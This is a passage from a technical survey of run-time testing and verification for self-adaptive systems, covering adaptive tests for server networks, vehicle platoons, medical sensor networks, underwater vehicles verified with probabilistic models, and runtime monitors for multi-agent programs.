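Suppose a test requires a message to reach all servers in 2 to 6 seconds, the safety limits are 1 and 8 seconds, and the message takes 6.2 seconds. Closeness is 1 − 0.2/6 ≈ 0.97, and the fitness is about 0.99. A child test with an upper bound of 6.5 seconds has a fitness of 1 and replaces its parent. If the message takes 9 seconds, validity is 0 and the fitness of the original test is only 0.2. Raising the upper bound to 8 seconds increases the fitness to 0.35, but Veritas cannot raise the bound past that safety limit.

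Fredericks compared seven ways of setting the size of the random changes, on the server network and on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner with 72 tests. All seven produced fitter tests than a control without adaptation, but they did not differ significantly from one another, probably because the safety limits leave such a narrow range that every search ends up with similar values. A simple rule that moves the nearest bound to the measured value might work equally well.

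### Fewer misleading tests, longer runs

Fredericks and Cheng simulated networks of 15 to 30 servers, which had to distribute 100 to 200 messages in 300 time steps. Of the 36 tests, 7 were fixed and 29 were adaptable. For comparison, they used a handwritten plan with a single list of tests, which ran every test whose conditions were met and never adapted any. They did 50 runs.

With Proteus, the network ran fewer tests overall and significantly fewer irrelevant ones. It also had fewer false passes and false failures. But the comparison introduced the labels and the new expected values together, so it does not show the effect of each.

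The result for irrelevant tests matters least, because a test counted as irrelevant only if its relevance was 0. In the example above, the measured capacity would have to rise to 220 for relevance to reach 0. Even a server with no capacity left would have a relevance of 0.17. Irrelevant tests were rare with either plan. The paper plots them on a scale from 0 to 4 per run, while running all 36 tests once at every time step would mean 10,800 test executions.

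The simulation took a mean of 23.0 seconds with testing, 13.9 seconds with testing disabled and 13.8 seconds with the testing code removed, so it took about 66% longer with testing. Most of the extra time went into managing the tests, not into running or adapting them, so better engineering could reduce it. Memory use hardly changed.

It is less clear whether testing altered the network's behaviour. The network reconfigured itself 23.0 times per run with testing and 17.3 times without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but an increase of a third is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. Fredericks and Cheng also found that testing delays the utility functions' measurements, so they sample a slightly different state, which could affect the network.

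The study measured how relevant the tests were, not how many faults they found. The researchers assumed that every utility function was correct, so they attributed every disagreement to the test. They also modified the simulation to expose data that the servers' sensors would not normally provide, including the variables behind the network's decisions. Tests on a real network would probably have less data available.

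### Learning to accept a fault

An adapted test may pass despite a fault. Suppose a server's free capacity falls from 100 to 60, either because a technician has removed a disk for repair or because a bug prevents the server from deleting old files. The measurement is the same in either case, and Proteus adapts the test if the utility is above 0. This is correct if a disk was removed, but it hides the evidence if there is a bug.

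The process can also repeat. With an expected value of 60 and the same variance of 20, any capacity from 40 to 80 passes. When the bug has reduced the capacity to 35, the relevance is 1 − 25/80 ≈ 0.69, and Proteus adapts the test again. A fault that grows slowly enough may not cause any failed tests between adaptations.

The fitness formula encourages this, because a test becomes fitter when its range includes whatever the system is doing. The higher fitness in the experiments is therefore not evidence that the adapted tests find faults better.

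Safety limits restrict the damage, but they need careful calculation. If a limit keeps the expected value from falling below 50, a measured value of 32.5 can still pass, because the tolerance extends below the expected value. An engineer who needs a capacity of 50 must set the limit at about 73.

The utility function is a useful safeguard if it uses different data from the test. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, both can be wrong, and Proteus records a true pass. Even with good data, a violation counts only when the score reaches 0, so a network that has spent 999 of its budget of 1,000 still passes with a score of 0.001.

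Still, a test that fails for weeks because a disk was removed is of little use, since engineers soon learn to ignore it. Adapting the expected value is reasonable when it describes the circumstances, such as the size of the installed disk, but dangerous when it is based on what users need. The fixed tests protect those needs, provided the engineers have classified every test correctly.

A safer approach is to adapt a test only when there is an independent reason, such as a maintenance record of the removed disk. *Runtime Testing of Dynamically Adaptable and Distributed Component-based Systems* (Lahami, 2017) uses changes in the specification as the reason. When a system changes its behaviour, the method compares the old and new formal specifications to determine which tests to rerun, modify, remove or generate. A bug that changes the behaviour but not the specification therefore leaves the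 tests unchanged. However, somebody has to keep the specification up to date, which is hard when the change is an unexpected disk failure.

Some tests need no exact expected value. Bertolino and colleagues report that field tests often use metamorphic relations, which describe how the results of several executions should be related. For example, if a server sends the same file by two routes, the copies should be identical, whatever the capacity of the disks. This test stays valid when the context changes, but it would miss a fault that slows both routes equally.

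Researchers could find out how serious the problem is by inserting known faults into the network and counting how many the tests still detect after several rounds of adaptation.

### Testing without disturbing the users

Bertolino and colleagues illustrate the side effects of live testing with an imaginary online shop. A test order may buy a real product, incur delivery costs and take the last item in stock from a customer. In the data network, a test file would use bandwidth and, unless someone deletes it, space on every server. The simulation had no users to disturb, so the experiment provides little evidence about this problem.

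There are several ways to isolate a test from normal operation, each with a drawback:

- The system can run the test on a duplicate component, but this takes extra resources, and the duplicate may still affect its surroundings.
- It can block ordinary requests during the test, which delays users.
- It can tag test data so that other components recognize them, but then every component has to handle the tags correctly.
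- It can switch a component into a special test mode, which its developers must have built in.

Bertolino and colleagues conclude that isolation is still largely an open problem. Most of the 80 studies in their survey assume that an isolation mechanism exists, and experiments that measure its overhead are rare. Only six studies explicitly discuss user involvement, and only one makes security and privacy a main focus. Lahami's framework addresses part of the problem with an isolation layer, and distributes the tests according to the resources and connections available on each machine.

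Some companies accept the risk of testing on a live system. Netflix has long tested the robustness of its cloud services this way, which is possible because nothing safety-critical depends on them. If a test interrupts a film, the viewer can restart it, but interrupting the flight of a drone over a crowd could endanger people.

### Platoons of vehicles and rules that only recommend

In a platoon, autonomous vehicles drive together behind a leader. Vehicles can ask to join, leave, or take over the lead, so they have more independence than the servers. An adaptation policy recommends when they should take each action and rates each recommendation's utility as high, medium or low. For instance, a leader with less than 33% battery should hand over the lead (high utility), and a follower with more battery than the leader may take over (medium utility).

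A vehicle that ignores a recommendation has not violated anything, so a monitor cannot return a verdict of false for a single case. In *Online Testing of Dynamic Reconfigurations w.r.t. Adaptation Policies*, Dadeau, Gros and Kouchnarenko instead calculate a frequency for each rule by dividing the number of times vehicles follow it by the number of times it becomes applicable. If the software implements the policy faithfully, every high-utility rule should have a higher frequency than every medium-utility rule, and every medium-utility rule should have a higher frequency than every low-utility rule.

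To produce enough cases, a test generator sends random events to the simulated vehicles, using a small model of what can happen to a vehicle from outside. At each step, a vehicle driving alone has a 3% chance of asking to join a platoon, and the driver of a vehicle in a platoon has a 2% chance of forcing it to leave. Before choosing an event, the generator checks the log to see whether the vehicle has meanwhile joined or left a platoon. The researchers call this online testing because each step depends on how the system has responded so far.

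There were between 100 and 250 vehicles at a time, in up to 25 platoons, and each test had 100,000 steps. Dadeau and colleagues wrote six versions of the decision software, modelled on designs from the literature:

| How the software chooses among applicable rules | Four high-utility rules | Two medium-utility rules | Two low-utility rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| By priority, which rises while a rule waits | 67.2–82.8% | 10.6%, 29.7% | 16.0%, 11.5% |
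| The same, with a higher priority for one medium rule | 71.3–87.9% | 25.5%, 30.0% | 17.3%, 10.9% |
| By priority, taking turns when priorities are equal | 64.7–76.0% | 23.1%, 31.4% | 14.9%, 9.4% |
| By priority only | 72.3–92.9% | 25.0%, 30.2% | 17.2%, 11.4% |
| A low-utility rule in 20% of cases | 56.6–68.2% | 17.0%, 29.7% | 19.1%, 24.4% |
| The first applicable rule in the list | 0–22.9% | 4.2%, 26.2% | 10.4%, 23.3% |

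In the original version, vehicles followed one medium-utility rule in 10.6% of cases, less often than either low-utility rule (11.5% and 16.0%). The smaller difference could be chance, but the larger one is harder to attribute to chance. After the researchers raised this rule's priority, its frequency rose to 25.5% and the rules' frequencies matched the order of their utilities. The last two versions also failed the comparison, which is unsurprising because they deliberately pick low-utility rules or ignore utility.

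The method needs no detailed model of the vehicles, so it can compare very different designs. But correct frequencies do not show that a vehicle made the right choice at any particular moment. The results may also depend on assumptions about drivers, who might leave platoons much more often on a real road.

### Tests made from patients' records

Testing on the live system is unacceptable when a mistake could harm a patient. In *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data*, Silva, Caldas and colleagues (2025) therefore collect data from the field and run the tests in house. Their method, AdapTA, tests a network of body sensors that uses measurements such as heart rate, temperature and blood pressure to assign one of five risk levels.

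They took a database of 12,000 intensive-care patients and grouped the patients by age, body mass index or type of ward. For each group and each vital sign, they calculated how often the readings moved between low, medium and high risk. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains generate artificial readings, the sensor software turns these into a risk level, and AdapTA compares this level with the one it predicts. A test passes if the two are at most one level apart.

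The tests adapt in three situations. Silva and colleagues ran each version five times, with and without adaptation:

| Situation | Adaptation | Tests passed without adaptation | Tests passed with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor switches off or on | Ignore the readings of inactive sensors | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| The network monitors a different patient | Adjust the weight of heart rate and blood pressure | 89.6% | 72.5% |
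| At least two readings show high risk | Test at these moments instead of at fixed intervals | 88.1% | 61.4% |

Silva and colleagues regard a lower pass rate as better because the tests reveal more failures. Fredericks and Cheng, by contrast, counted fewer false failures as an improvement. Neither measure establishes how many real faults the tests found. For example, tests that always expected the wrong answer would have a pass rate of zero, the best possible by Silva and colleagues' measure, even if the system worked correctly.

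To adapt the expected levels to different patients, the researchers chose the weights themselves, from 1 for patients of normal weight to 2 for the most obese. The expected levels for normal-weight patients therefore don't change, and their pass rate stays at 86.1%. The additional failures among the other patients come from the new expected levels, and they are faults only if the weights are medically correct.

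The failures with inactive sensors are easier to interpret. The software keeps using a sensor's last reading after the sensor switches off, so an old low-risk value could hide that a patient is getting worse. The software works as programmed, but the tests reveal a questionable design decision.

Testing at critical moments leaves the expected levels unchanged, so the lower pass rate suggests that the software makes more mistakes at those moments. However, part of the difference may come from the pass rule, which accepts three answers when the expected level is in the middle of the scale but only two when it is the highest.

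Another weakness is that each of an artificial patient's vital signs has its own chain, so the readings vary independently, whereas a real patient's heart rate and blood pressure may well deteriorate together. As with the ambulance and its backup, assuming independence can greatly understate how often two problems coincide, and these coincidences trigger the critical tests.

Silva and colleagues also corrected three bugs in the published sensor software before measuring the pass rates. Because of one bug, the software did not notify its other components when a sensor switched on or off.

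## Underwater vehicles: recomputing the chance of success during a mission

Tests and satisfaction rates describe what a system has done so far, but an unmanned underwater vehicle also needs an estimate of whether it is still likely to complete its mission, because its operator often cannot reach it. Run-time quantitative verification calculates this estimate during the mission. The vehicle keeps a probabilistic model of its own behaviour, updates the probabilities from what it observes, and rechecks the requirements. If its configuration no longer meets them, it searches for one that does. The main underwater studies used simulated vehicles.

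### A formula with a probability in it

The model is usually a Markov chain, like the ones that generated the artificial patients' readings. Suppose a vehicle cleans the mooring of a floating wind turbine with a water jet. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.70, fails harmlessly with 0.28 and causes serious damage with 0.02. After a harmless failure, the vehicle tries again. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, require that the probability of ever causing damage is at most 5%:

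P≤0.05 [F damage]

F is the "eventually" operator of linear temporal logic, and P≤0.05 means that the formula in brackets must have a probability of at most 0.05 of being true. If *p* is the probability of damage, then *p* = 0.02 + 0.28*p*, because a harmless failure puts the vehicle back where it started. This gives *p* = 0.02/0.72 ≈ 0.028, which is below 0.05, so the requirement holds.

Now a current makes cleaning harder. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of only 0.30 and fails harmlessly with 0.68, so *p* rises to 0.02/0.32 ≈ 0.063. The requirement no longer holds because the vehicle needs more attempts, although each attempt is no more dangerous than before and no damage has occurred. A trace monitor for "damage never occurs" would still return "undecided". If the vehicle limits itself to four attempts, the probability falls to 0.049 and it can continue.

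Many underwater models use continuous time and give each move a rate instead of a probability. If a sensor takes measurements at a rate of *r* per second, the probability that it takes the next one within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At four measurements per second, the probability of taking the next one within a quarter of a second is 63%. For larger models, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM does the calculation.

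### Three sensors and 147 configurations

Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, first applied the method to underwater vehicles. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, developed the example further. Their vehicle has three sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as salinity. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed, and it has four requirements:

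- It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- Its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it uses the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy and travel time.
- If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, it stops.

Travelling slowly gives more measurements per metre, and more accurate ones, but uses more energy per metre. Combining 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second with seven combinations of active sensors gives 147 configurations.

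In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements per second. Sensor 3 then drops to one per second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors now take only 18 measurements over that distance, too few even if all were accurate. The controller checks the 147 configurations, switches on sensor 1, switches off sensor 3 and raises the speed to 3.2 metres per second. The model predicts that this will give 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres. On a laptop, verifying each configuration took less than 10 milliseconds, and verifying all of them took less than 1.5 seconds.

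If the vehicle had kept its original configuration throughout the simulated mission, it would sometimes have taken as few as 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres. This shows it needed to adapt, but a simple rule that switches on a spare sensor might have worked nearly as well.

The predicted 21 is also an average. If accurate measurements occur at random around this average, about 38% of the 10-metre stretches contain fewer than 20. The configuration meets the requirement as the researchers formalized it, but an engineer who needs 20 measurements on almost every stretch should set a limit on the probability of getting fewer.

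Another weakness is that the vehicle observes how often each sensor reports, but calculates the share of accurate reports from the vehicle's speed and the sensor's specifications. If algae cover a sensor that keeps reporting at its normal rate, the model does not change. Comparing the sensors' readings could reveal some of these faults, since all the sensors measure the same property.

A sensor that is switched off provides no observations, so the vehicle occasionally switches degraded sensors on for a short time to check whether they have recovered. This is a small run-time test, and for sensor 2 the switching alone uses 9.5 joules.

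Verification time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Six sensors with the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations. Gerasimou and colleagues save time by reusing recent results, verifying likely future situations in advance, and accepting a nearly optimal configuration. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) mentions methods that verify a family of configurations together.

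Engineers can also do most of the algebra before the mission. In the cleaning example, the probability of damage is *d*/(*d* + *s*), where *d* and *s* are the probabilities of damage and success in one attempt, so the vehicle only has to insert the latest values. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) uses such formulas for a robot that helps people dress, so the robot needs no model checker while it works.

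### Each vehicle verifies its own model

A single model of a team has to represent every combination of the vehicles' states. Three vehicles with 100 states each have up to 100³ = 1,000,000 joint states, but their separate models have only 300 states in total. Slow communication also prevents a central controller from keeping a model of the whole team up to date.

Calinescu, Gerasimou and Banks (2015), in *Self-Adaptive Software with Decentralised Control Loops*, therefore let each vehicle verify only its own model. Their method, DECIDE, has four stages:

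1. Each vehicle calculates a capability summary, a short list of what it can contribute and how much energy each option takes.
2. It sends the summary to the other vehicles.
3. Each vehicle calculates the cheapest combination of contributions that meets the team's requirements. All of them use the same method and the same summaries, so they arrive at the same division of work without negotiating.
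4. Each vehicle adjusts its speed and sensors to deliver its own contribution. If it no longer can, or if a vehicle joins or leaves, the team divides the work again.

The study gives this summary for a vehicle with two sensors, calculated for the worst conditions within a range that has a probability of 95%:

| Sensors switched on | Accurate measurements per minute (at least) | Energy per minute (at most) |
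|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 J |
| Sensor 1 | 94 | 435 J |
| Sensor 2 | 193 | 535 J |
| Both | 279 | 984 J |

Suppose three such vehicles together need 500 measurements per minute. The solution that uses the least energy is for each to run sensor 2, which gives 579 measurements for 1,605 joules. If vehicle 3 breaks down, vehicles 1 and 2 must each switch on a second sensor, which gives 558 measurements for 1,968 joules. But if only vehicle 1 receives notice of the breakdown, vehicle 2 continues with one sensor, and the team takes only 279 + 193 = 472 measurements, fewer than it needs, even though each vehicle delivers the number it calculated. DECIDE relies on the communication software to report such breakdowns, so its guarantee depends on the messages arriving.

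In the simulation, three vehicles with three sensors each had to take 1,000 accurate measurements per minute, with at least two vehicles measuring at any time. Each stage of DECIDE took less than 40 milliseconds of computing time. After a major change, a vehicle sent 71 bytes to each of the others, which takes about a quarter of a second over a typical underwater link. With a check every five seconds, the team recovered from failures in less than 5.8 seconds.

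Verifying a joint model took more than 4,200 seconds for two vehicles and would have taken an estimated 983.5 days for three. The three-vehicle estimate is extrapolated from a small sample of configurations, but even a large error would not make the joint model usable during a mission. The time saved comes from splitting the model, and a central computer could also collect the summaries and divide the work. The advantage of decentralization is that the team can continue if any one computer fails.

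DECIDE used 18% to 21% more energy than an ideal team whose sensors always worked at their normal rates. Part of this increase comes from caution, since each vehicle commits only to what it can deliver in bad conditions. The 95% figure applies to each vehicle separately, so if their conditions are independent, all three are within the expected range only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time.

### Two out of three must finish

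Reliability requirements can be more sensitive to a single vehicle. Suppose at least two of three vehicles must finish their routes with a probability of at least 0.95, and each finishes with a probability of 0.9. If the vehicles succeed or fail independently, the team's probability is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Then one vehicle develops a thruster fault, and its model now gives it a 0.6 probability of finishing. The probability that the other two both finish is 0.81. The probability that exactly one of them finishes is 0.18, and in that case the team also needs the damaged vehicle to finish. The team's probability of success is now 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.918, so it must reconfigure.

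The team could give the damaged vehicle a shorter route, which would have to raise its probability of success from 0.6 to 0.78. Alternatively, the two healthy vehicles could raise theirs from 0.90 to 0.94, perhaps by switching off some sensors to save energy. The vehicles can compare these options using three numbers, without a joint model.

### When one current affects them all

The calculation fails if the vehicles have a common reason not to finish. Suppose there is a strong current on 10% of missions. Each vehicle then finishes with a probability of 0.45, and otherwise with 0.95. On average, each still finishes with a probability of 0.9:

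| Current | Share of missions | One vehicle finishes | At least two of three finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| Strong | 10% | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| All missions | 100% | 0.90 | 0.936 |

The team's chance of success is below the required 0.95, although three separate models that leave out the current would give 0.972. If nothing is known about how the vehicles' failures are related, the guaranteed chance is only 0.85, which is the value when failures always occur in pairs.

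DECIDE computes reliability by multiplying the vehicles' probabilities, which is correct only if they are independent. It adds their expected numbers of measurements, which is correct even if the vehicles' conditions are related, so the measurement requirement is less vulnerable to such dependence than a reliability requirement would be. A strong current could still make all three vehicles miss their promised contributions at once.

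One remedy is to give two values in every vehicle's summary, one for weak currents and one for strong. The team calculates its result for each kind of current and then averages them, as in the table. If the vehicles can measure the current, they should use the result for that current instead of the average. In a strong current the relevant probability is 0.425, and the team should probably turn back. This remedy keeps the models separate, but the summaries grow with every shared condition, and the engineers have to think of each condition in advance.

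### Estimates that are wrong or late

The probabilities can also be wrong. If all three vehicles have the same probability of finishing, the team needs that probability to be at least about 0.865, so it can tolerate an estimate of 0.9 that is too high by at most 0.035. Engineers would need the outcomes of about 280 independent missions to estimate a probability of 0.9 this precisely with 95% confidence. The model lets the vehicle instead estimate the rates of frequent events, such as sensor reports, and calculate the probability of success from them.

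When conditions change, estimates tend to lag. The dressing robot combines an initial estimate with its observations, counting the initial estimate as *c* observations. Suppose an underwater vehicle uses this rule for its cleaning attempts, with an initial estimate of 0.9 and *c* = 10. A current then reduces the true probability of success to 0.3, and three of the next ten attempts succeed. The new estimate is (10 × 0.9 + 3)/20 = 0.6, still twice the true value. With *c* = 2 it would be 0.4, but then two unlucky failures in calm water would halve the estimate from 0.9 to 0.45. The robot also gives older observations less weight, which helps after a long period of stable conditions.

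Zhao and colleagues replace single estimates with ranges. Suppose experts expect 2 to 4 failed attempts per hour of cleaning, and the engineers give this opinion as much weight as 1 to 5 hours of observation. The vehicle then fails 10 times in 2 hours. The lowest estimate is (5 × 2 + 10)/(5 + 2) ≈ 2.9 failures per hour, and the highest is (1 × 4 + 10)/(1 + 2) ≈ 4.7. The range reflects disagreement about the starting assumptions, but it does not include every plausible rate, and in this example it excludes the observed rate of 5 failures per hour.

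Estimating the rate of serious damage requires a different method, because the vehicle should never observe such damage. The engineers only state how confident they are that the rate is below certain limits, and each hour of cleaning without damage lowers the estimate.

In a simulated mission, a vehicle had to inspect six moorings and clean those that needed it. Before its first attempt at the third mooring, all eight plans for the rest of the mission met the limits on damage and energy. Seven still met them after one failed attempt, and five after two. The third attempt succeeded. The vehicle's planning became more cautious after each failure, but a single run cannot show whether its estimated ranges contained the true rates.

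*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) also calculates a lower and an upper bound for each requirement, and accepts a plan only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement. These bounds allow for the model checker's numerical error, but not for wrong probabilities in the model.

### How hard it is to plan for errors

A team may also want a strategy that works for every probability within a range, whatever other agents do. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues study how much computation this takes in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In their example, two companies discharge wastewater into a river. If only one company treats its water, the river's quality rises from normal to high with a probability of 0.5. Either company can therefore guarantee a 50% chance of high quality at the next step. If each probability may be wrong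 by 0.05, the chance could be as low as 45%, so neither company can guarantee 50% alone.

Errors can also be linked. Suppose the probability of rising from normal to high is 0.5 + *x*, and the probability of then staying high is 0.75 − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 0.25. The probability of both is (0.5 + *x*)(0.75 − *x*), which is at least 0.375. If the two values could vary separately over the same ranges, the worst case would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ignoring the link therefore makes the result too pessimistic. This is the opposite of the vehicles' result, which was too optimistic because it ignored the shared current.

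The difficulty depends on the kind of error and on the agents' memory:

- **Separate errors:** An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a target is reached with the required probability under every strategy, provided the agents observe the full state.
- **Strategies with limited memory and partial observation:** The problem is in a class called Σ₂ᴾ, if the team's strategies are deterministic. Roughly, the algorithm has to find a choice that works against every response, and known methods can take exponential time. This also holds for linked errors with a fixed number of parameters.
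- **Any number of linked parameters:** The upper bound rises to a harder class that involves equations over real numbers.
- **Unlimited memory and partial observation:** No algorithm can solve the problem in general, even without errors in the probabilities.

Most of these results are upper bounds, so faster algorithms may exist. For vehicles with small computers, the bounds are still a reason to choose from a short list of prepared strategies and to describe shared conditions with as few parameters as possible.

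### Renewing the evidence during the mission

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe or suitable for a particular use. Engineers normally finish it before release, but if a vehicle changes its configuration, part of the evidence soon becomes outdated. Calinescu and colleagues therefore developed ENTRUST, a method that completes the argument during operation.

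Before the mission, the engineers verify with an ordinary model checker that the controller cannot get stuck and that it stops the vehicle if the search takes longer than two seconds. They leave gaps in the argument for the evidence on measurements, energy and cost. After each reconfiguration, the controller fills them with its latest results, such as the predicted 21 measurements at 3.2 metres per second. It stores every version of the argument, so investigators can later see why the vehicle chose a particular configuration.

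The new evidence and the decision both come from the same model, so if the model leaves out a strong current, every new version of the argument leaves it out too. The method also assumes that the requirements are right and that the vehicle carries out commands correctly. Engineers have to establish both separately. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested ENTRUST in the real world.

In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) call for new evidence throughout a system's life and require the argument to be updated before the system does anything that the previous version did not cover. The underwater vehicle does not quite meet this requirement, because after a sensor slows down, the vehicle can travel for up to two seconds, or 10 metres at full speed, with evidence that no longer applies. Weyns and colleagues also note that the parts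 of a decentralized system can hardly have accurate knowledge of the whole. Each vehicle in a team could therefore have a different version of the argument.

*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) still lists assurance after adaptation as an open problem. It adopts an adaptation loop with a separate stage for checking each plan's safety. Such a stage would not close the underwater vehicle's two-second gap, because the old configuration stays active during the check. The vehicle could close most of the gap by stopping as soon as a sensor's rate changes significantly, but then it would also stop for many changes that turn out to be harmless.

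## Agent programs: checking messages and assumptions about the environment

Like the underwater vehicle's calculations, proofs about agent programs depend on a model that may be wrong. The beliefs and plans of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent are explicit in its program, so engineers can prove how it will react to any combination of beliefs. They cannot prove what messages people and other agents will send it, or how the traffic around it will behave. But they can describe the sequences of events they expect, and a monitor can compare these with what happens. Researchers have done this for conversations between agents and for an agent's environment, using trace expressions and a language that grew out of them, the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML).

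### Intercepting messages between agents

Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, add a monitor to JaCaMo, a framework for programming teams of BDI agents. Their test system helps hospital staff assign patients to beds. An operator agent represents a member of staff, who writes or talks to a chatbot. An assistant agent answers with the help of others, such as a validator that checks a proposed plan and an optimiser that suggests a better one. Each message passes through up to four stages:

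1. A program called the Sniffer records the message.
2. A connecting component converts it to a standard data format and sends it to the monitor.
3. The monitor compares it with the protocol and returns a verdict.
4. If there is a violation, the connecting component adds a belief to a separate Monitor agent, whose plans determine the response. Typically, it warns the agents involved.

The other agents need no checking code of their own, and developers can replace the RML monitor with another kind.

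In RML, an event is a set of labelled values, such as "sender: operator" and "receiver: assistant". An event type lists only the values that matter, and it matches every event that contains them. A protocol combines event types with these operators:

- **Sequence** (t₁ t₂): the second part follows the first.
- **Choice** (t₁ ∨ t₂): one of the two parts occurs.
- **Interleaving** (t₁ | t₂): both parts occur, mixed in any way that keeps the order within each. Two exchanges of two messages each can mix in six ways.
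- **Intersection** (t₁ ∧ t₂): the events satisfy both parts at once.
- **Repetition** (t\*): the part occurs any number of times, including zero.

Event types can also contain variables, which take their values from the first matching event. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), which uses RML to specify rewards for learning agents, gives the example of an agent that moves north by a distance *y* and whose next move must be south by the same *y*.

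### No change of subject

One protocol in the hospital system stops the user from changing the subject while a decision is pending. With shorter names, it looks like this:

```
Main     = Request*
Request  = validate Answer
Answer   = (result Decision) ∨ any_answer
Decision = choice Answer
```

Here, `validate` is the operator's request to check a plan, and `result` is a reply from the assistant that contains a result. The operator must respond with a `choice`, such as accepting the plan, declining it or asking for an optimised one. The monitor reports a violation when a message arrives that the protocol does not accept at that point:

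| Step | Correct exchange | Monitor then accepts | Incorrect exchange | Monitor then accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator requests validation | an answer | operator requests validation | an answer |
| 2 | assistant sends a result | a choice | assistant sends a result | a choice |
| 3 | operator accepts the plan | an answer | operator asks about another patient's bed | nothing: violation |
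| 4 | assistant confirms | a new request | | |

The published protocol has a gap, however, because a reply with a result also matches `any_answer`, which only requires a message from the assistant to the operator. The exchange could therefore count as finished after step 2, and the operator could request validation of a second plan without deciding on the first. Developers could close the gap by excluding results from `any_answer` or by using a monitor that always prefers the left-hand alternative.

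### An answer before the next question

The other protocol applies to any two agents, *a* and *b*:

```
Main = {let a, b; question(a, b) answer(b, a)}*
```

If Alice asks Bob a question, the next message must be Bob's answer to Alice. The variables then become free again, so developers do not have to change the protocol when they add an agent.

This rule can reject correct behaviour. In the hospital, the operator asks the assistant for a bed, and the assistant asks the optimiser before it replies. If the monitor receives every message, the assistant's question violates the rule. Two unrelated pairs of agents that talk at the same time also violate it, unless the developers interleave a separate copy of the protocol for each pair.

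To permit delegation, the protocol would have to let *b* complete its own exchanges before answering, and let those exchanges contain others. The monitor would then need to keep a list of open questions, which can grow without limit. Linear temporal logic cannot express a rule that allows exchanges to be nested to unlimited depth, which is one reason to use a more expressive language like RML.

### After a violation

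The longer journal version, also titled *RV4JaCa*, includes a log of a real violation. The assistant suggests bed 2233 for a patient and asks the user to confirm, but the user instead asks whether bed 3134 would suit another patient. The Monitor agent informs the assistant, which apologises and asks the user to answer the earlier question first. However, another agent starts to check bed 3134 before the violation appears in the log, so the monitor detected the change of subject but did not prevent its first effects. This would have been harmful if the message had moved a patient rather than asked about a bed.

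Engelmann and colleagues leave recovery to the developers of each application and give no figures for delays or missed violations. Recovery is also a problem for the monitor. The protocol accepts no further message after a violation, but if the user then answers the earlier question, the monitor should accept the answer.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that use language models by separating attempts from completed effects. Suppose a monitor checks that an agent never requests an action without approval. One unapproved request makes the verdict permanently false, even if the system blocks the request. If the system blocks everything after a false verdict, it will also block later requests that have approval. A better check for blocking considers only the current request and the effects that have occurred. A second monitor can keep the permanent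 verdict for the records. Resetting the monitor after each blocked request is risky because it may erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect under certain conditions. All effects must pass through the checkpoint one at a time, the check must reject every unsafe effect, and a rejection or monitor failure must stop the action. RV4JaCa does not meet these conditions because it lets messages through before the verdict arrives.

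### A proof that depends on the driver

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses trace expressions to describe an agent's environment instead of a conversation. The agent is a car's cruise control, which can have four beliefs about its surroundings: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions about the environment, a model checker must consider all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of these beliefs after every action.

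The researchers make two assumptions. The driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. This leaves 10 of the 16 combinations. The method then has four steps:

1. Engineers write the assumptions as a trace expression. For example, after "driver accelerates" appears, "driver brakes" may not appear until "driver accelerates" has gone.
2. Software translates the expression into a model of the environment that produces only the permitted combinations.
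3. A model checker runs the actual agent program in this modelled environment and checks the requirement.
4. When the agent controls a real or simulated car, a monitor built from the same expression checks each belief that appears or disappears.

The requirement is G (safe → G F (safe ∨ braking)), which means that once the car's agent has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or braking. Adding assumptions about the environment reduced the proof from 4,906 states to 1,677, and its running time from 30 minutes and 37 seconds to 8 minutes and 22 seconds. A handwritten model without assumptions had also needed 4,906 states, which suggests that the translation works correctly when there are no constraints.

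The researchers then changed the program so that the car no longer overrides its driver. The requirement still holds with the assumptions but now fails without them, because a driver who keeps accelerating in danger stops the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, the researchers caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor reported the violation at the moment they accelerated.

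### What a violated assumption shows

A violation shows that the environment has done something the proof did not cover, so the proof no longer applies to the current run. It does not show that the car has broken its requirement or is in danger. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver who presses both pedals at once might not cause a crash.

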